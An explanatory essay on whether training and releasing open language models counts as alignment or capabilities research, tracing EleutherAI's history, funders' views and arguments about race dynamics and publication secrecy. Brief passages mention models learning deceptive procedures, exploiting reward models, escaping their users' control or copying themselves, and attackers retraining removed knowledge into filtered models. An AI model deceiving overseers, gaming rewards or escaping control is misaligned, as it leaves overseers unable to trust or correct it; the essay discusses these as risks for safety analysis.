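# Open AI model training as alignment work: the arguments, and how funders separate alignment from capabilities research

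## What open training groups do, and why their work is hard to classify

An open training group trains artificial intelligence (AI) models and publishes them for anyone to download, study and change. The group discussed most in arguments about AI safety is EleutherAI, a non-profit that began in 2020 as a chat server for volunteers. Its members have argued that publishing capable models helps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Critics reply that this work adds to the danger by making AI more powerful and more widely available. The disagreement matters for funding because some charitable funders want to pay for alignment research without paying for faster AI progress in general.

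### Pretraining, weights and checkpoints

A language model is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, and the program produces gibberish. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. A training procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and shifts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After billions of these corrections, the program can write fluent prose, and its weights encode a good deal of information about the world. Developers then train it further in shorter rounds, for instance on answers that people have rated, to turn it into a usable assistant.

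Most of the cost of training a model comes from pretraining, the first stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI shapes the models that learn from it, reports that this stage uses most of a modern model's computing and data. It also cites evidence that models resist later training and revert towards tendencies they picked up in pretraining. If that evidence holds up, anyone studying where a model's dispositions come from has to examine pretraining, which few people outside large companies can afford to run.

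Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on their own examples. With a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, a researcher can see when an ability appeared or resume training from an early copy with a different recipe. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, published a set of models called Olmicro for this purpose on 30 November 2026. The set has five small models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and includes checkpoints from throughout their training, along with the code and logs.

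### Open-weight and fully open models

The word "open" covers two different practices. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its makers disclose how they built it. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually its checkpoints. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) puts Meta's Llama and the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi in the open-weight group, and EleutherAI's and Ai2's models among those that come with data and code. Some releases fall in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

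Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) reports that James Landay of Stanford University calls publishing only a model's weights "open distribution". Users can run the model on their own machines but cannot find out what went into it.

Some checks on a model can't be done with its weights alone. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, told a US Senate forum that writers can use the training data to check whether a model learned from their work (*EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*). Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used the data and checkpoints of Ai2's Olmo 3 to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models look better than they are. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) includes this among several cases.

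### Alignment research and capabilities research

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems, including very capable ones, reliably act as their developers and users intend. For example, Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), used the data and code from the later stages of Ai2's training to investigate a model whose safety behaviour had got worse. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced the decline to individual training examples, each recording a preference for one answer over another, and then tested targeted changes to reduce the decline.

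Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. Ai2 does this kind of work too. Its Olmo Hybrid model combines two designs for processing text, and according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), it matches earlier models with much less training data, in some cases about half. That result is useful to any company that trains models, whether or not it is concerned about AI risk.

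A capabilities externality is a gain in general AI ability as a side effect of work done for another purpose. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about alignment did much to develop the method, but it also turned awkward text predictors into assistants that millions of people wanted to use, which helped draw money into the field.

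A project can meet both of these definitions, because alignment research is defined by what the researchers intend and capabilities research by the work's main effects. Two people who agree on every fact about a project may therefore classify it differently.

### EleutherAI from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, but did not release the weights. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Leahy told VentureBeat that the project began as "something of a joke". The volunteers had almost no budget. They started on processors that Leahy could use through a Google research programme, and then the cloud company CoreWeave offered them more. According to a July 2021 retrospective by the group, EleutherAI, no money changed hands, and CoreWeave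 asked instead for public thanks, a compressed version of the model that would be easier to run, and publication of the weights.

Since OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, the volunteers assembled their own, an 800-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile, which they published around the start of 2021. In March 2021 they released two GPT-Neo models, the larger with 2.7 billion weights, which they had left unreleased for months because they thought of them as practice runs. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, followed that June, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in early 2022. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by members of the group, each was the largest public English-language model of its type when it was released, excluding an 11-billion-weight model that performed badly. GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest of the group's models, was about a ninth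 of the size of GPT-3.

The group's own accounts differ on how much alignment had to do with its early work. The 2021 retrospective calls safety research "always a primary motivation", and Phang and colleagues also date the focus on alignment to the group's beginning. A later EleutherAI post, *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, says that many core members thought alignment important but that it "was not the primary focus" at first. The later account fits the early output better. After a year, the group had produced a dataset, three language models and a good deal of software, and it described a single forum post as its first contribution to the wider alignment community. Some founders may well have had safety in mind from the start, as their later actions suggest, but it took up little of the group's labour for the first year or two.

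Three of EleutherAI's leaders then left to work on alignment. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, an alignment research company, and Gao went to OpenAI. In early 2023 those who remained turned the volunteer collective into a non-profit research institute under Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, with Leahy on the board. By then other organisations were publishing large models too. EleutherAI wrote at the time that it had trained models because researchers like its members needed hands-on access to them, and that it was now free to do the research it had wanted them for. Its best-known release of that year, Pythia, is a family of models with checkpoints and a record of the order of each model's training data, so that others can study the training process.

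EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It divides its work into open-source AI (datasets, training software and models), the science of how models learn, and safety. The first of its three stated aims is to research the interpretability and alignment of open models. The other two are to keep the ability to study such models from being limited to a few companies, and to educate people about the technology and its risks.

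Some of EleutherAI's pretraining runs are themselves safety experiments. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models on text from which they had filtered out dangerous material. They wanted safeguards that would still work once outsiders had the weights. Refusal training is fragile, and as their paper *Deep Ignorance* points out, filters on a company's own interface have no effect once the model is on someone else's machine.

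### The other groups, and what they say they are for

EleutherAI is no longer the only organisation of its kind, nor the largest. Lambert's October 2026 list of fully open developers also includes Ai2, Hugging Face, the company behind the SmolLM models, and Marin, a collaborative lab. The European Open Source AI Index, which scores models on how much their makers disclose, adds YuLan, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, and the Swiss model Apertus. These groups' models are small by current standards. Ai2's Olmo 3 model in the index has 32 billion weights, and the first Apertus release has 70 billion. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.

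Few of these groups present their work as alignment research. Marin invites anyone who shares its "vision of open science and open-source" to help build models, and publishes its code, data and mistakes as it goes. The Apertus team, at the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, wants a public alternative to commercial AI. When the national supercomputing centre CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 in July 2026, it described the long-term goal as sovereign AI infrastructure and listed a cantonal translation service and a local newsroom among the model's uses.

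Ai2 is harder to classify. Its stated purpose is open science, and most of what it publishes about its models concerns reproducibility and access. But it has also argued that open research leads to safer AI, because fixes made from outside a closed model tend to patch one narrow behaviour at a time. Here Ai2 describes alignment as a benefit of openness, which is a weaker claim than saying it trains models for the sake of alignment.

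EleutherAI makes the stronger claim for part of its work, as does Geodesic Research, a newer non-profit behind the work on alignment pretraining. Geodesic says its mission is to find ways to give a model good dispositions early enough that they last through the rest of its training. As early as 2022, Phang and colleagues compared EleutherAI, their own group, with BigScience, the collaboration that trained the BLOOM model, and LAION, a German non-profit known for its image datasets. They found little or no focus on technical alignment in either.

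### The funders

Two charitable funders matter most to the question of what counts as alignment work. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants, many to individuals, for projects that could reduce the risk of global catastrophe, with AI as its main concern. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a far larger grantmaker with a programme for technical AI safety research. Its money comes chiefly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One safety funder turned EleutherAI down, and another later paid for part of its work.

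Government programmes fund open training for reasons other than alignment. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's open models, $77 million of it from Nvidia. The foundation's official in charge spoke of faster discovery, replicable research and American leadership. A funder with those goals does not need to decide whether a training run is alignment research. Alignment is also not the issue for Ai2's main private backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, which prefers applied AI to costly model-building. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* links that preference to the departure of several senior researchers, including the leader of the Olmo project.

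### One training run, two uses

A safety funder has to decide whether a project is alignment or capabilities research, and the project's content often gives little help. An interpretability researcher could use Olmicro's checkpoints to find the point in training at which a model starts to flatter its users. An engineer at a company could use the same checkpoints to find out which training recipe makes a model learn fastest. Ai2 recommends the models both for comparing design choices and for tracing how abilities emerge. It has also estimated that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploration before the final model. When that exploration is published, other groups don't have to repeat it, whatever they plan to build.

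The overlap between alignment and capabilities work also appears outside non-profits. OpenAI says its Pretraining Safety team aims to build "safer, more capable base models", without suggesting that the two aims might conflict. EleutherAI has undertaken to check that a project will not on balance increase existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, even when the project is ostensibly about alignment. This concedes the critics' premise that work labelled as alignment can still do net harm. Both sides can therefore accept that one training run may serve alignment and capabilities at once, but they disagree about which effect is larger and whether a funder could tell in advance.

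## The view that training and releasing open models is alignment work

Some people count open training as alignment work because it gives alignment researchers models to study. If dangerously powerful AI turns out to be a larger version of today's language models, researchers can begin learning to control it by experimenting on existing models. Many of those experiments require the weights. In 2021 the companies with the largest models kept the weights private and employed far more people on capabilities than on alignment. A group that trained a similar model and published it could therefore let more people work on alignment. Engineers who only wanted more capable AI could download the model too, but on this view they would gain little they didn't already have.

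### EleutherAI's 2021 case for release

EleutherAI gave its reasons for releasing models in a short 2021 post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, while it was still trying to build a model like GPT-3. It called the decision a trade-off and concluded that release would do more good than harm because it would enable more safety research.

In the post, EleutherAI first argues that interpretability researchers need access to the model itself, because they have to inspect the values inside it and a company's interface shows them little beyond its answers. Small models are not always a substitute, because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only at larger sizes. EleutherAI also took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would be a scaled-up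 transformer (the design behind GPT-3) without any radically new idea. GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, so the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world. Researchers therefore had some time to safely study an early relative of the system that worried them.

EleutherAI estimated that OpenAI did more than 99% of GPT-3's damage when it published the paper describing the model. The paper showed that the design was simple and that spending more money on it produced better results. After that, any well-funded organisation could build a similar model. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best, and EleutherAI's post lists six similar projects, including Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese model Wudao 2.0. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could.

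The group also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. It thought those actors would get the technology anyway, so withholding a model would mainly hold back the people studying it. It said the same about disinformation and compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that the answer to doctored images had not been to ban image editing or research on it.

Neither 99% figure was calculated, and both are best read as "nearly all". The claim about dangerous actors also needs the premise that the most dangerous people are the ones with money. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) supplied it in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the paper on EleutherAI's largest model, where they wrote that governments and companies able to train large models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than a random individual is. That is plausible for propaganda, which costs money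 to spread widely, but less so for a weapon that a few people could make with expert help, since free weights might give a poor group something it could never have built.

### The alignment argument in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper

The first version of the paper, from February 2022, states the view most fully. Black and colleagues wrote that transformative AI was approaching and would cause catastrophic damage if its values did not match human ones. Much of the alignment literature was theoretical, they said, because nobody knew what powerful AI would look like. Progress in language models had made it more likely that powerful AI would be built with roughly today's methods, so they backed prosaic alignment, which is alignment research that makes this assumption.

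They proposed five kinds of experiment:

- **Interpretability.** Researchers could look inside a model for deceptive procedures before these cause harm.
- **Reward models.** A system trained by trial and error needs an automatic stand-in for human judgement, and it may learn to exploit the stand-in's mistakes. A language model has absorbed a great deal of human writing about what people value, so it might make a stand-in that is harder to fool.
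- **Reasoning in words.** A model could write out its steps for people to check, although the paper warns that the written steps may have nothing to do with how the model reaches its decision.
- **Simulated agents.** A prompt can make a model play a character with goals. Researchers could test whether such characters seek power less than systems trained to maximise a score.
- **Research assistance.** Models could suggest alignment ideas or draft papers for people to review. The authors concede that this could speed up capabilities research as well.

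Some of these need the weights much more than others. Interpretability is impossible without them, and building a reward model usually means training the language model further. Researchers can do much of the work on written reasoning and simulated characters by prompting a company's model through an interface. Black and colleagues accepted that this is enough for some alignment research.

They reasoned that nobody could stop all capabilities research, so work that advances alignment more than capabilities should reduce existential risk. They expected their model to add little to capabilities because the companies pushing hardest already had much better models, and the most valuable discovery, that larger models work better, was already public. Under a forum post on AI acceleration by Hobbhahn and Räuker, an EleutherAI commenter similarly argued that the group's models were too far behind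 the frontier to contribute much to capabilities, and that there was a significant chance useful alignment research required access to large language models. Someone defending the post replied that the model would help safety research, but that researchers with no interest in safety could benefit from the same access.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on what it means to advance alignment "more". Hobbhahn and Räuker estimated that about one AI paper in a hundred concerned safety. If a released model saves every researcher the same number of hours, capabilities research gains about a hundred times as many hours in total, although both fields speed up by the same percentage. Equal speedups are not enough for EleutherAI's purpose, because Black and colleagues believed that alignment was far behind and would not catch up at current rates. The release has to speed up alignment by a larger percentage.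 A small field that lacks models to work on could plausibly gain that much, even if most people who download the model work on something else.

The April 2022 version makes a different case. It leaves out the passage on transformative AI and existential risk, and it addresses AI ethics researchers, who study the harms of present systems, as well as alignment researchers. It now cites a "differential impact" in favour of people with less funding and infrastructure as a key factor in the authors' decision. This is a weaker argument for a safety funder, because a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI also fits that description.

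### Hands-on research outside the companies

Other supporters of open models make a case that doesn't depend on EleutherAI's circumstances. They expect alignment to come from many practical improvements, found by changing models and seeing what happens, rather than from a theoretical breakthrough. In 2023 even the largest companies probably had no more than about fifty people each working on interpretability and alignment, and those teams watched one another closely and tended to pursue similar ideas. There were far more academics and hobbyists, and they had less reason to follow the same plan.

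If every developer had stopped publishing large language models in 2019, before GPT-2, outsiders could still have studied image classifiers and Google's early model BERT. But they would have had no open text generator on which to do most of the interpretability work that followed. How much alignment research has relied on openly trained models is an empirical question, but losing all of them would clearly have hindered some of it.

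Supporters also argue that closed models hamper alignment research more than capabilities research. A company can build a product on another company's model through an interface, and has a commercial reason to train its own model. A researcher who wants to trace a model's reasoning or alter its dispositions usually needs access to its weights. This is the best reason to think that open release could speed up alignment research by a larger percentage than capabilities research.

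The argument that open models let more people work on alignment is weaker. Some of the outside work counted as alignment is hobbyists training open models on human feedback, a technique that has also advanced capabilities. Having more people also helps less if methods that work on current models fail on much more capable ones.

### The limits that supporters set

These arguments do not justify publishing everything. In its 2021 post, EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. A model that size would be about 5,700 times as large as GPT-3 and more than 350 times as large as Kimi K3, so a limit set there has never stopped anyone from releasing a model. The same reasoning could justify withholding a smaller model if it had abilities that nobody had yet seen.

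EleutherAI's founders also ruled out releasing anything that would push the frontier, and the group delayed or withheld some findings for that reason. Black and colleagues wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". According to Phang and colleagues, the group weighed the release of major models and datasets seriously, but because it worked on a public chat server, it could not review every conversation in the same way and relied on the community's norms instead.

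After the founders left, EleutherAI made its check for a net increase in existential risk one of three tests for new projects. The other two are that its volunteers and partners should be enthusiastic, and that the project should be one that EleutherAI is better placed to do than anyone else or that others have neglected. The risk test matters most to a funder but is the vaguest. EleutherAI did not set a method or threshold for it, or give anyone outside the group a say. A funder who asks whether a project passed learns what EleutherAI believes about the project, which is useful but not independent evidence.

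Supporters of the more general case for open models would change their minds if open models overtook those of the leading companies, or if developers published agents that could escape their users' control and survive on the internet by themselves.

### Premises that depend on the date

Several of these premises were judgements about 2021 or 2022. The table separates them from the ones that depend less directly on the date.

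| Premise | Does it depend on the date? | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Much alignment research needs a model's weights | Only if companies begin to give outsiders equivalent access | Publication loses its main benefit |
| Powerful AI will resemble current language models | No, this is a bet about technology | Experiments on current models teach much less |
| Outsiders have no comparable model to study | Yes | Training another one adds little access |
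| Models of this ability are not dangerous | Yes | The benefits have to outweigh a real harm |
| The group is well behind the frontier | Yes | The release may help the leading companies |
| The release reveals no important new method | It varies with each release | The damage has not already been done |

In 2021, a group behind the frontier could assume its models were harmless because the frontier models seemed harmless too. But a model that is six months behind is harmless only if the best models of six months ago were harmless.

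The gap has also become short for the strongest open-weight models. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put it at a few months. Kyle O'Brien, lead author on EleutherAI's study of filtered training data, writes that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable, Anthropic's leading public model, on benchmarks (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026). A reader disputed that comparison. Even if the reader is right, a developer in Moonshot's position can't use EleutherAI's 2021 argument, because it can't claim to be far behind and GPT-3's harmlessness is not evidence about a model this capable.

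EleutherAI's own models are still far behind. Those in the filtering study have 6.9 billion weights. For them, the premise about access has failed, because anyone can now download much larger models from other developers. EleutherAI says its focus broadened beyond releasing models because public access improved. A group in this position can still publish its models with little risk, but providing access is no longer a good enough reason to train them.

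### The view in 2025 and 2026

The case for training models is stronger when the training itself is the experiment. EleutherAI now says that it makes AI "legible, reproducible, and safer" by training and releasing what other researchers need. In the filtering study, for example, researchers trained several models from scratch with the same settings on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and changed only whether they had first filtered out text related to biological weapons. They could therefore attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filter, which nobody could have done with a finished model downloaded from elsewhere.

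According to EleutherAI, hardly anyone had studied the question in public, because pretraining is expensive and companies withheld details for fear of competitors and copyright suits. This argument for training does not weaken as more companies publish weights. It also applies to models far from the frontier, and even to models whose weights are never published, although publication lets others test the safeguards by attacking them, as EleutherAI has invited people to do.

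Geodesic Research, which O'Brien is helping to build, similarly calls itself one of the few non-profits able to test its approach by experiment (O'Brien). It doesn't always train models from scratch. In one recent experiment, the team continued training Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 120 billion weights. The team also learned about midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the later rounds of training, from Ai2's paper on Olmo 2. O'Brien recommends technical reports from Ai2, EleutherAI, Marin and Nvidia to other safety researchers. Geodesic therefore relies partly on work by developers who don't describe that work as alignment.

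In July 2026 Ai2 argued that independent researchers need a model's data, code and checkpoints to test claims about its safety, and should not have to rely on the developer's assurances. This argument would apply equally to small and frontier models, so it doesn't establish a point at which a developer should stop publishing. A funder worried about existential risk would need other grounds for setting that limit.

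A more radical version does not assume that the models are harmless. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. It still concludes that release is probably better on balance, because open models reduce the later risk of AI taking control by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay does not recommend campaigning for such releases.

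The result depends heavily on how large that later risk is. The essay puts expected deaths from advanced AI at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open release would offset its own harm if it lowered that toll by one part in 16,000, an effect too small to measure. If open models instead raised the toll by the same fraction, for instance by helping outsiders with capabilities research, the harm from releasing them would double. According to the essay, its conclusion will probably reverse once models can make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. The essay also says that giving safety researchers better access to closed models would greatly reduce the benefit of open ones.

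A commenter on the essay objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The reply was that people do use models with 70 billion parameters. If the objection is broadly right, most of the research benefit comes from small models, while large ones pose most of the danger. That would favour groups like EleutherAI and Ai2 over the companies that release the most capable open weights.

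O'Brien still expects open models to help safety researchers outside the companies, who can study them and, if the companies ration access to their own models, use them to do research work. He already faces one kind of restriction, since Fable's safeguards flag some of the engineering his safety research needs. He has stayed with Anthropic's models anyway because he finds their safeguards less trouble than switching to open models.

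By autumn 2026, O'Brien had come to think the filtering study painted "a too rosy picture", since an attacker can train the missing knowledge back into a model or supply it in the prompt. The paper had reported these limits, but he worries that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. If they do, the study could encourage the release of models that are not safe to publish. He plans to write a case study of the episode on how to keep well-intentioned safety research from doing net harm.

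## The view that open training groups do capabilities work and add to risk

Critics of open training classify it as capabilities work because of what it produces. To train a language model, a group has to assemble data, write software that keeps many processors busy at once, and find settings at which training doesn't break down. A company that wants a more capable model needs the same things, and an open training group gives them away. Some of the people who use them will do safety research, but the critics consider that a by-product. They argue that the work adds to risk if it brings dangerous models closer or lets more developers build them, even if the group's own models aren't dangerous.

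### Know-how and tools

A model becomes outdated quickly, but its training data and software stay useful for longer because later developers can train better models with them.

Building models also teaches skills that papers leave out. Leahy said in 2022 that he owed most of his knowledge, and his competitive advantage, to the period when he and others at EleutherAI were building models and examining them closely. He meant this as a defence, since he took that knowledge into alignment work at Conjecture. But it weakens EleutherAI's claim that OpenAI did 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper. If the paper left out much of what a developer needs to know, a group that works out the rest on a public server adds to the damage.

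Leahy replied that staff at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood what GPT-3 meant very quickly, and that only the alignment community had been slow. If so, EleutherAI taught the frontier developers little and mostly taught people outside those companies. This is a good answer to the charge that it sped up the leaders, but a weaker answer to the charge that it increased the number of groups able to train large models, since start-ups could learn from EleutherAI as easily as alignment researchers could.

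According to Leahy, the findings that EleutherAI held back included at least two capabilities advances that it discovered before anyone else. EleutherAI later published one of them, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Leahy thought the group had handled such discoveries very well for such an open community.

### People and money

A volunteer project that comes close to a famous company's result also draws attention to scaling, which means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. A critic can accept EleutherAI's claim that almost anyone could build such a model and still object to the demonstration, because some people who could have trained one would not otherwise have thought to try.

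Leahy's interviewer later made a rough estimate of the good and harm EleutherAI had done. A value of −1 means as much harm as the publication of the GPT-3 paper did. Each range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Effect of EleutherAI's work | Estimated range |
|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile, which leading companies also used | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Making machine learning researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 |
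| Models that might be released later using the same infrastructure | −1 to −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Making machine learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 to 1 |
| Core members moving into alignment careers | 0.25 to 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in prosaic alignment | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Creating a place where the two groups talk to each other | 0.35 to 0.8 |

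The low ends of the ranges add up to −1 and the high ends to 3.275. The interviewer concluded that EleutherAI was plausibly good on balance, but admitted that ranges can't properly be added this way. The numbers are one sympathetic person's guesses, but they still help the critics' case. The four effects of publishing and promoting models add up to between −1.9 and about zero, and all of the clear benefits come from changes in what people believed and worked on. A funder who accepted these estimates might want to support EleutherAI's community but not its models.

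Leahy doubted that the two could be separated. He thought machine learning researchers took alignment seriously at EleutherAI because its members built models themselves and shared the field's norms. He said that four of the five core members who changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI went into alignment. That is a real effect, but the careers of five core members are little evidence of what the server's thousands of other members went on to do.

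### Closer races

The theory behind the critics' view predates EleutherAI. In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected this openness to speed up AI progress only modestly. He worried more that it would make the race to build the first superintelligent AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

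In a close race, the leader can't pause without risking its lead. Bostrom's example is a control method that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can spend the six months, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful developer. The leader also can't accept a safety measure that makes its AI worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Developers who start from the same code may also reproduce the same flaw, which weakens the hope that many separate AIs would keep one another in check.

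Bostrom conceded several points in favour of openness. Developers can fool themselves about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities, so safety work may gain more from outside scrutiny. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving one company's product. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and developers who expect to share in those benefits have less reason to rush. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good if it didn't reveal too much else. He called his conclusions tentative. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness, and thought many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create human-level AI and decide its values.

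How much this applies to an open training group depends on how far it is behind the frontier. Bostrom thought openness had smaller downsides while advanced AI was still far off, because anything published early would have spread by the final stage anyway. GPT-NeoX-20B, which was far behind the frontier, fits this exception well, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 do not.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that even these pose a limited threat of AI takeover. It puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model, so companies that had aligned their own AIs would have six months to give warning and prepare. But the delay in Bostrom's example is also six months. A company that spent its whole lead on a control method would finish as the open models caught up, and if the lead is only a few months, as Casper estimated, it would finish too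 late. But closed competitors are often even closer behind, so removing open models would not by itself give the leader time to pause.

### Precedents that are hard to reverse

In principle, a group could publish early and stop when its models become dangerous. Bostrom saw two difficulties with this. Openness can become a norm, or a commitment that a developer can't easily drop. And if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, a group that starts by publishing gives up a valuable option. But a developer that keeps the option to close can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and making that promise is one of the main reasons to be open.

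In 2019, before EleutherAI existed, Leahy spent about two weeks replicating GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the theory of alignment, persuaded him not to release the result, arguing that doing so would set a bad precedent. A year later he helped start the project to replicate GPT-3.

In EleutherAI's defence, his interviewer said that nobody had expected the server to attract thousands of people, and that by then the leaders could hardly tell volunteers who had worked for months that the models would stay private. One reader thought this eloquently described a general way that people come to contribute to existential risk. The reader had a point, because a group that finds it too awkward to disappoint its volunteers by withholding a harmless model will find it no easier to withhold a dangerous one.

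Other groups could also follow EleutherAI's example of releasing models without sharing its caution. Leahy said that several other open-source groups, some of them offshoots of EleutherAI, believed in releasing everything. He strongly disagreed with them and thought that what they were making was a bad idea. Still, it is hard to know how much of today's openness is due to EleutherAI, because large companies have commercial reasons to publish weights and would have had them even if EleutherAI had not released GPT-J.

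### Good motives and direct capabilities work

Several of the companies now racing to build more powerful AI were founded by people worried about safety, but that concern did not stop them from advancing capabilities. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, recounts that the company's two scientific founders met at a safety lecture. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then planned OpenAI as a more responsible rival, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough.

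The same history came up in a 2023 public discussion of the LTFF, the funder that turned EleutherAI down. A potential donor said they would send several hundred thousand dollars at once if they didn't suspect that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities. A fund manager said that nobody could promise the fund's grants did more good than harm, and that the movement around AI safety had very likely helped cause some of the worst accelerations of the past decade. Another participant replied that almost none of this acceleration came from safety research gone wrong, and that it came from people who worked directly on capabilities, or close to them, and had some justification for doing so.

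A second manager agreed that this described the overwhelming majority of cases. GPT-3, for instance, was not a side effect of alignment research. The manager's one exception was early applied work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research only incidentally related to it, so safety research probably helps capabilities much less than it helps safety.

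That is reassuring about interpretability but worrying about model training. An interpretability researcher tries to explain a finished model. If the explanation helps an engineer build a better one, the help is incidental, and the tenfold discount applies. A team doing ordinary pretraining succeeds, as a company's team does, when its model predicts text well for the computing power used, so its contribution to capabilities gets no discount. Saying that it trains models for the sake of safety doesn't help the team's case, since the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had a similar reason.

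The argument is weaker than it looks, though. Nobody in the discussion counted the advances, and people who fund safety research have an interest in believing that it rarely backfires. The exception, training on human feedback, did so much to popularise AI assistants that this side effect of safety research may be among the most consequential advances.

Direct work on capabilities also advances the field only if it produces something new. GPT-3 did, whereas GPT-J mostly repeated OpenAI's earlier work at a smaller size. Some training runs have a different goal, such as those in EleutherAI's filtering study, which succeeded because they produced models with less knowledge of biological weapons. The argument is therefore stronger against a group that trains the best general model it can afford than against one that trains models to test a safeguard.

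### Publishing less

Some alignment organisations have responded to these worries by keeping their research private. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

Soares explained the risk with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, makes computers more reliable but no faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out like that, he thought MIRI should spread them widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Similar ideas might open new routes to powerful AI years later. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, so it chose to wait.

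Another reason for the policy was psychological. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats where nobody expected to share anything. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems, and called this a real drawback.

According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's policy of silence was useful, if only because it would show the field what happens when a research group stops sharing its work. But the silence also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how the policy worked out. In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to policy and outreach.

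Leahy and Black's company, Conjecture, wrote more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covers information that could speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Staff mark each project as secret (only people on a written list may know about it), private to certain groups, or public. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start out secret. Staff may publish private work only if everyone on the project agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves.

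The company keeps its lists short because secrets leak. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is only 21%. Under the policy, staff should also assume that anything they make public will stay public.

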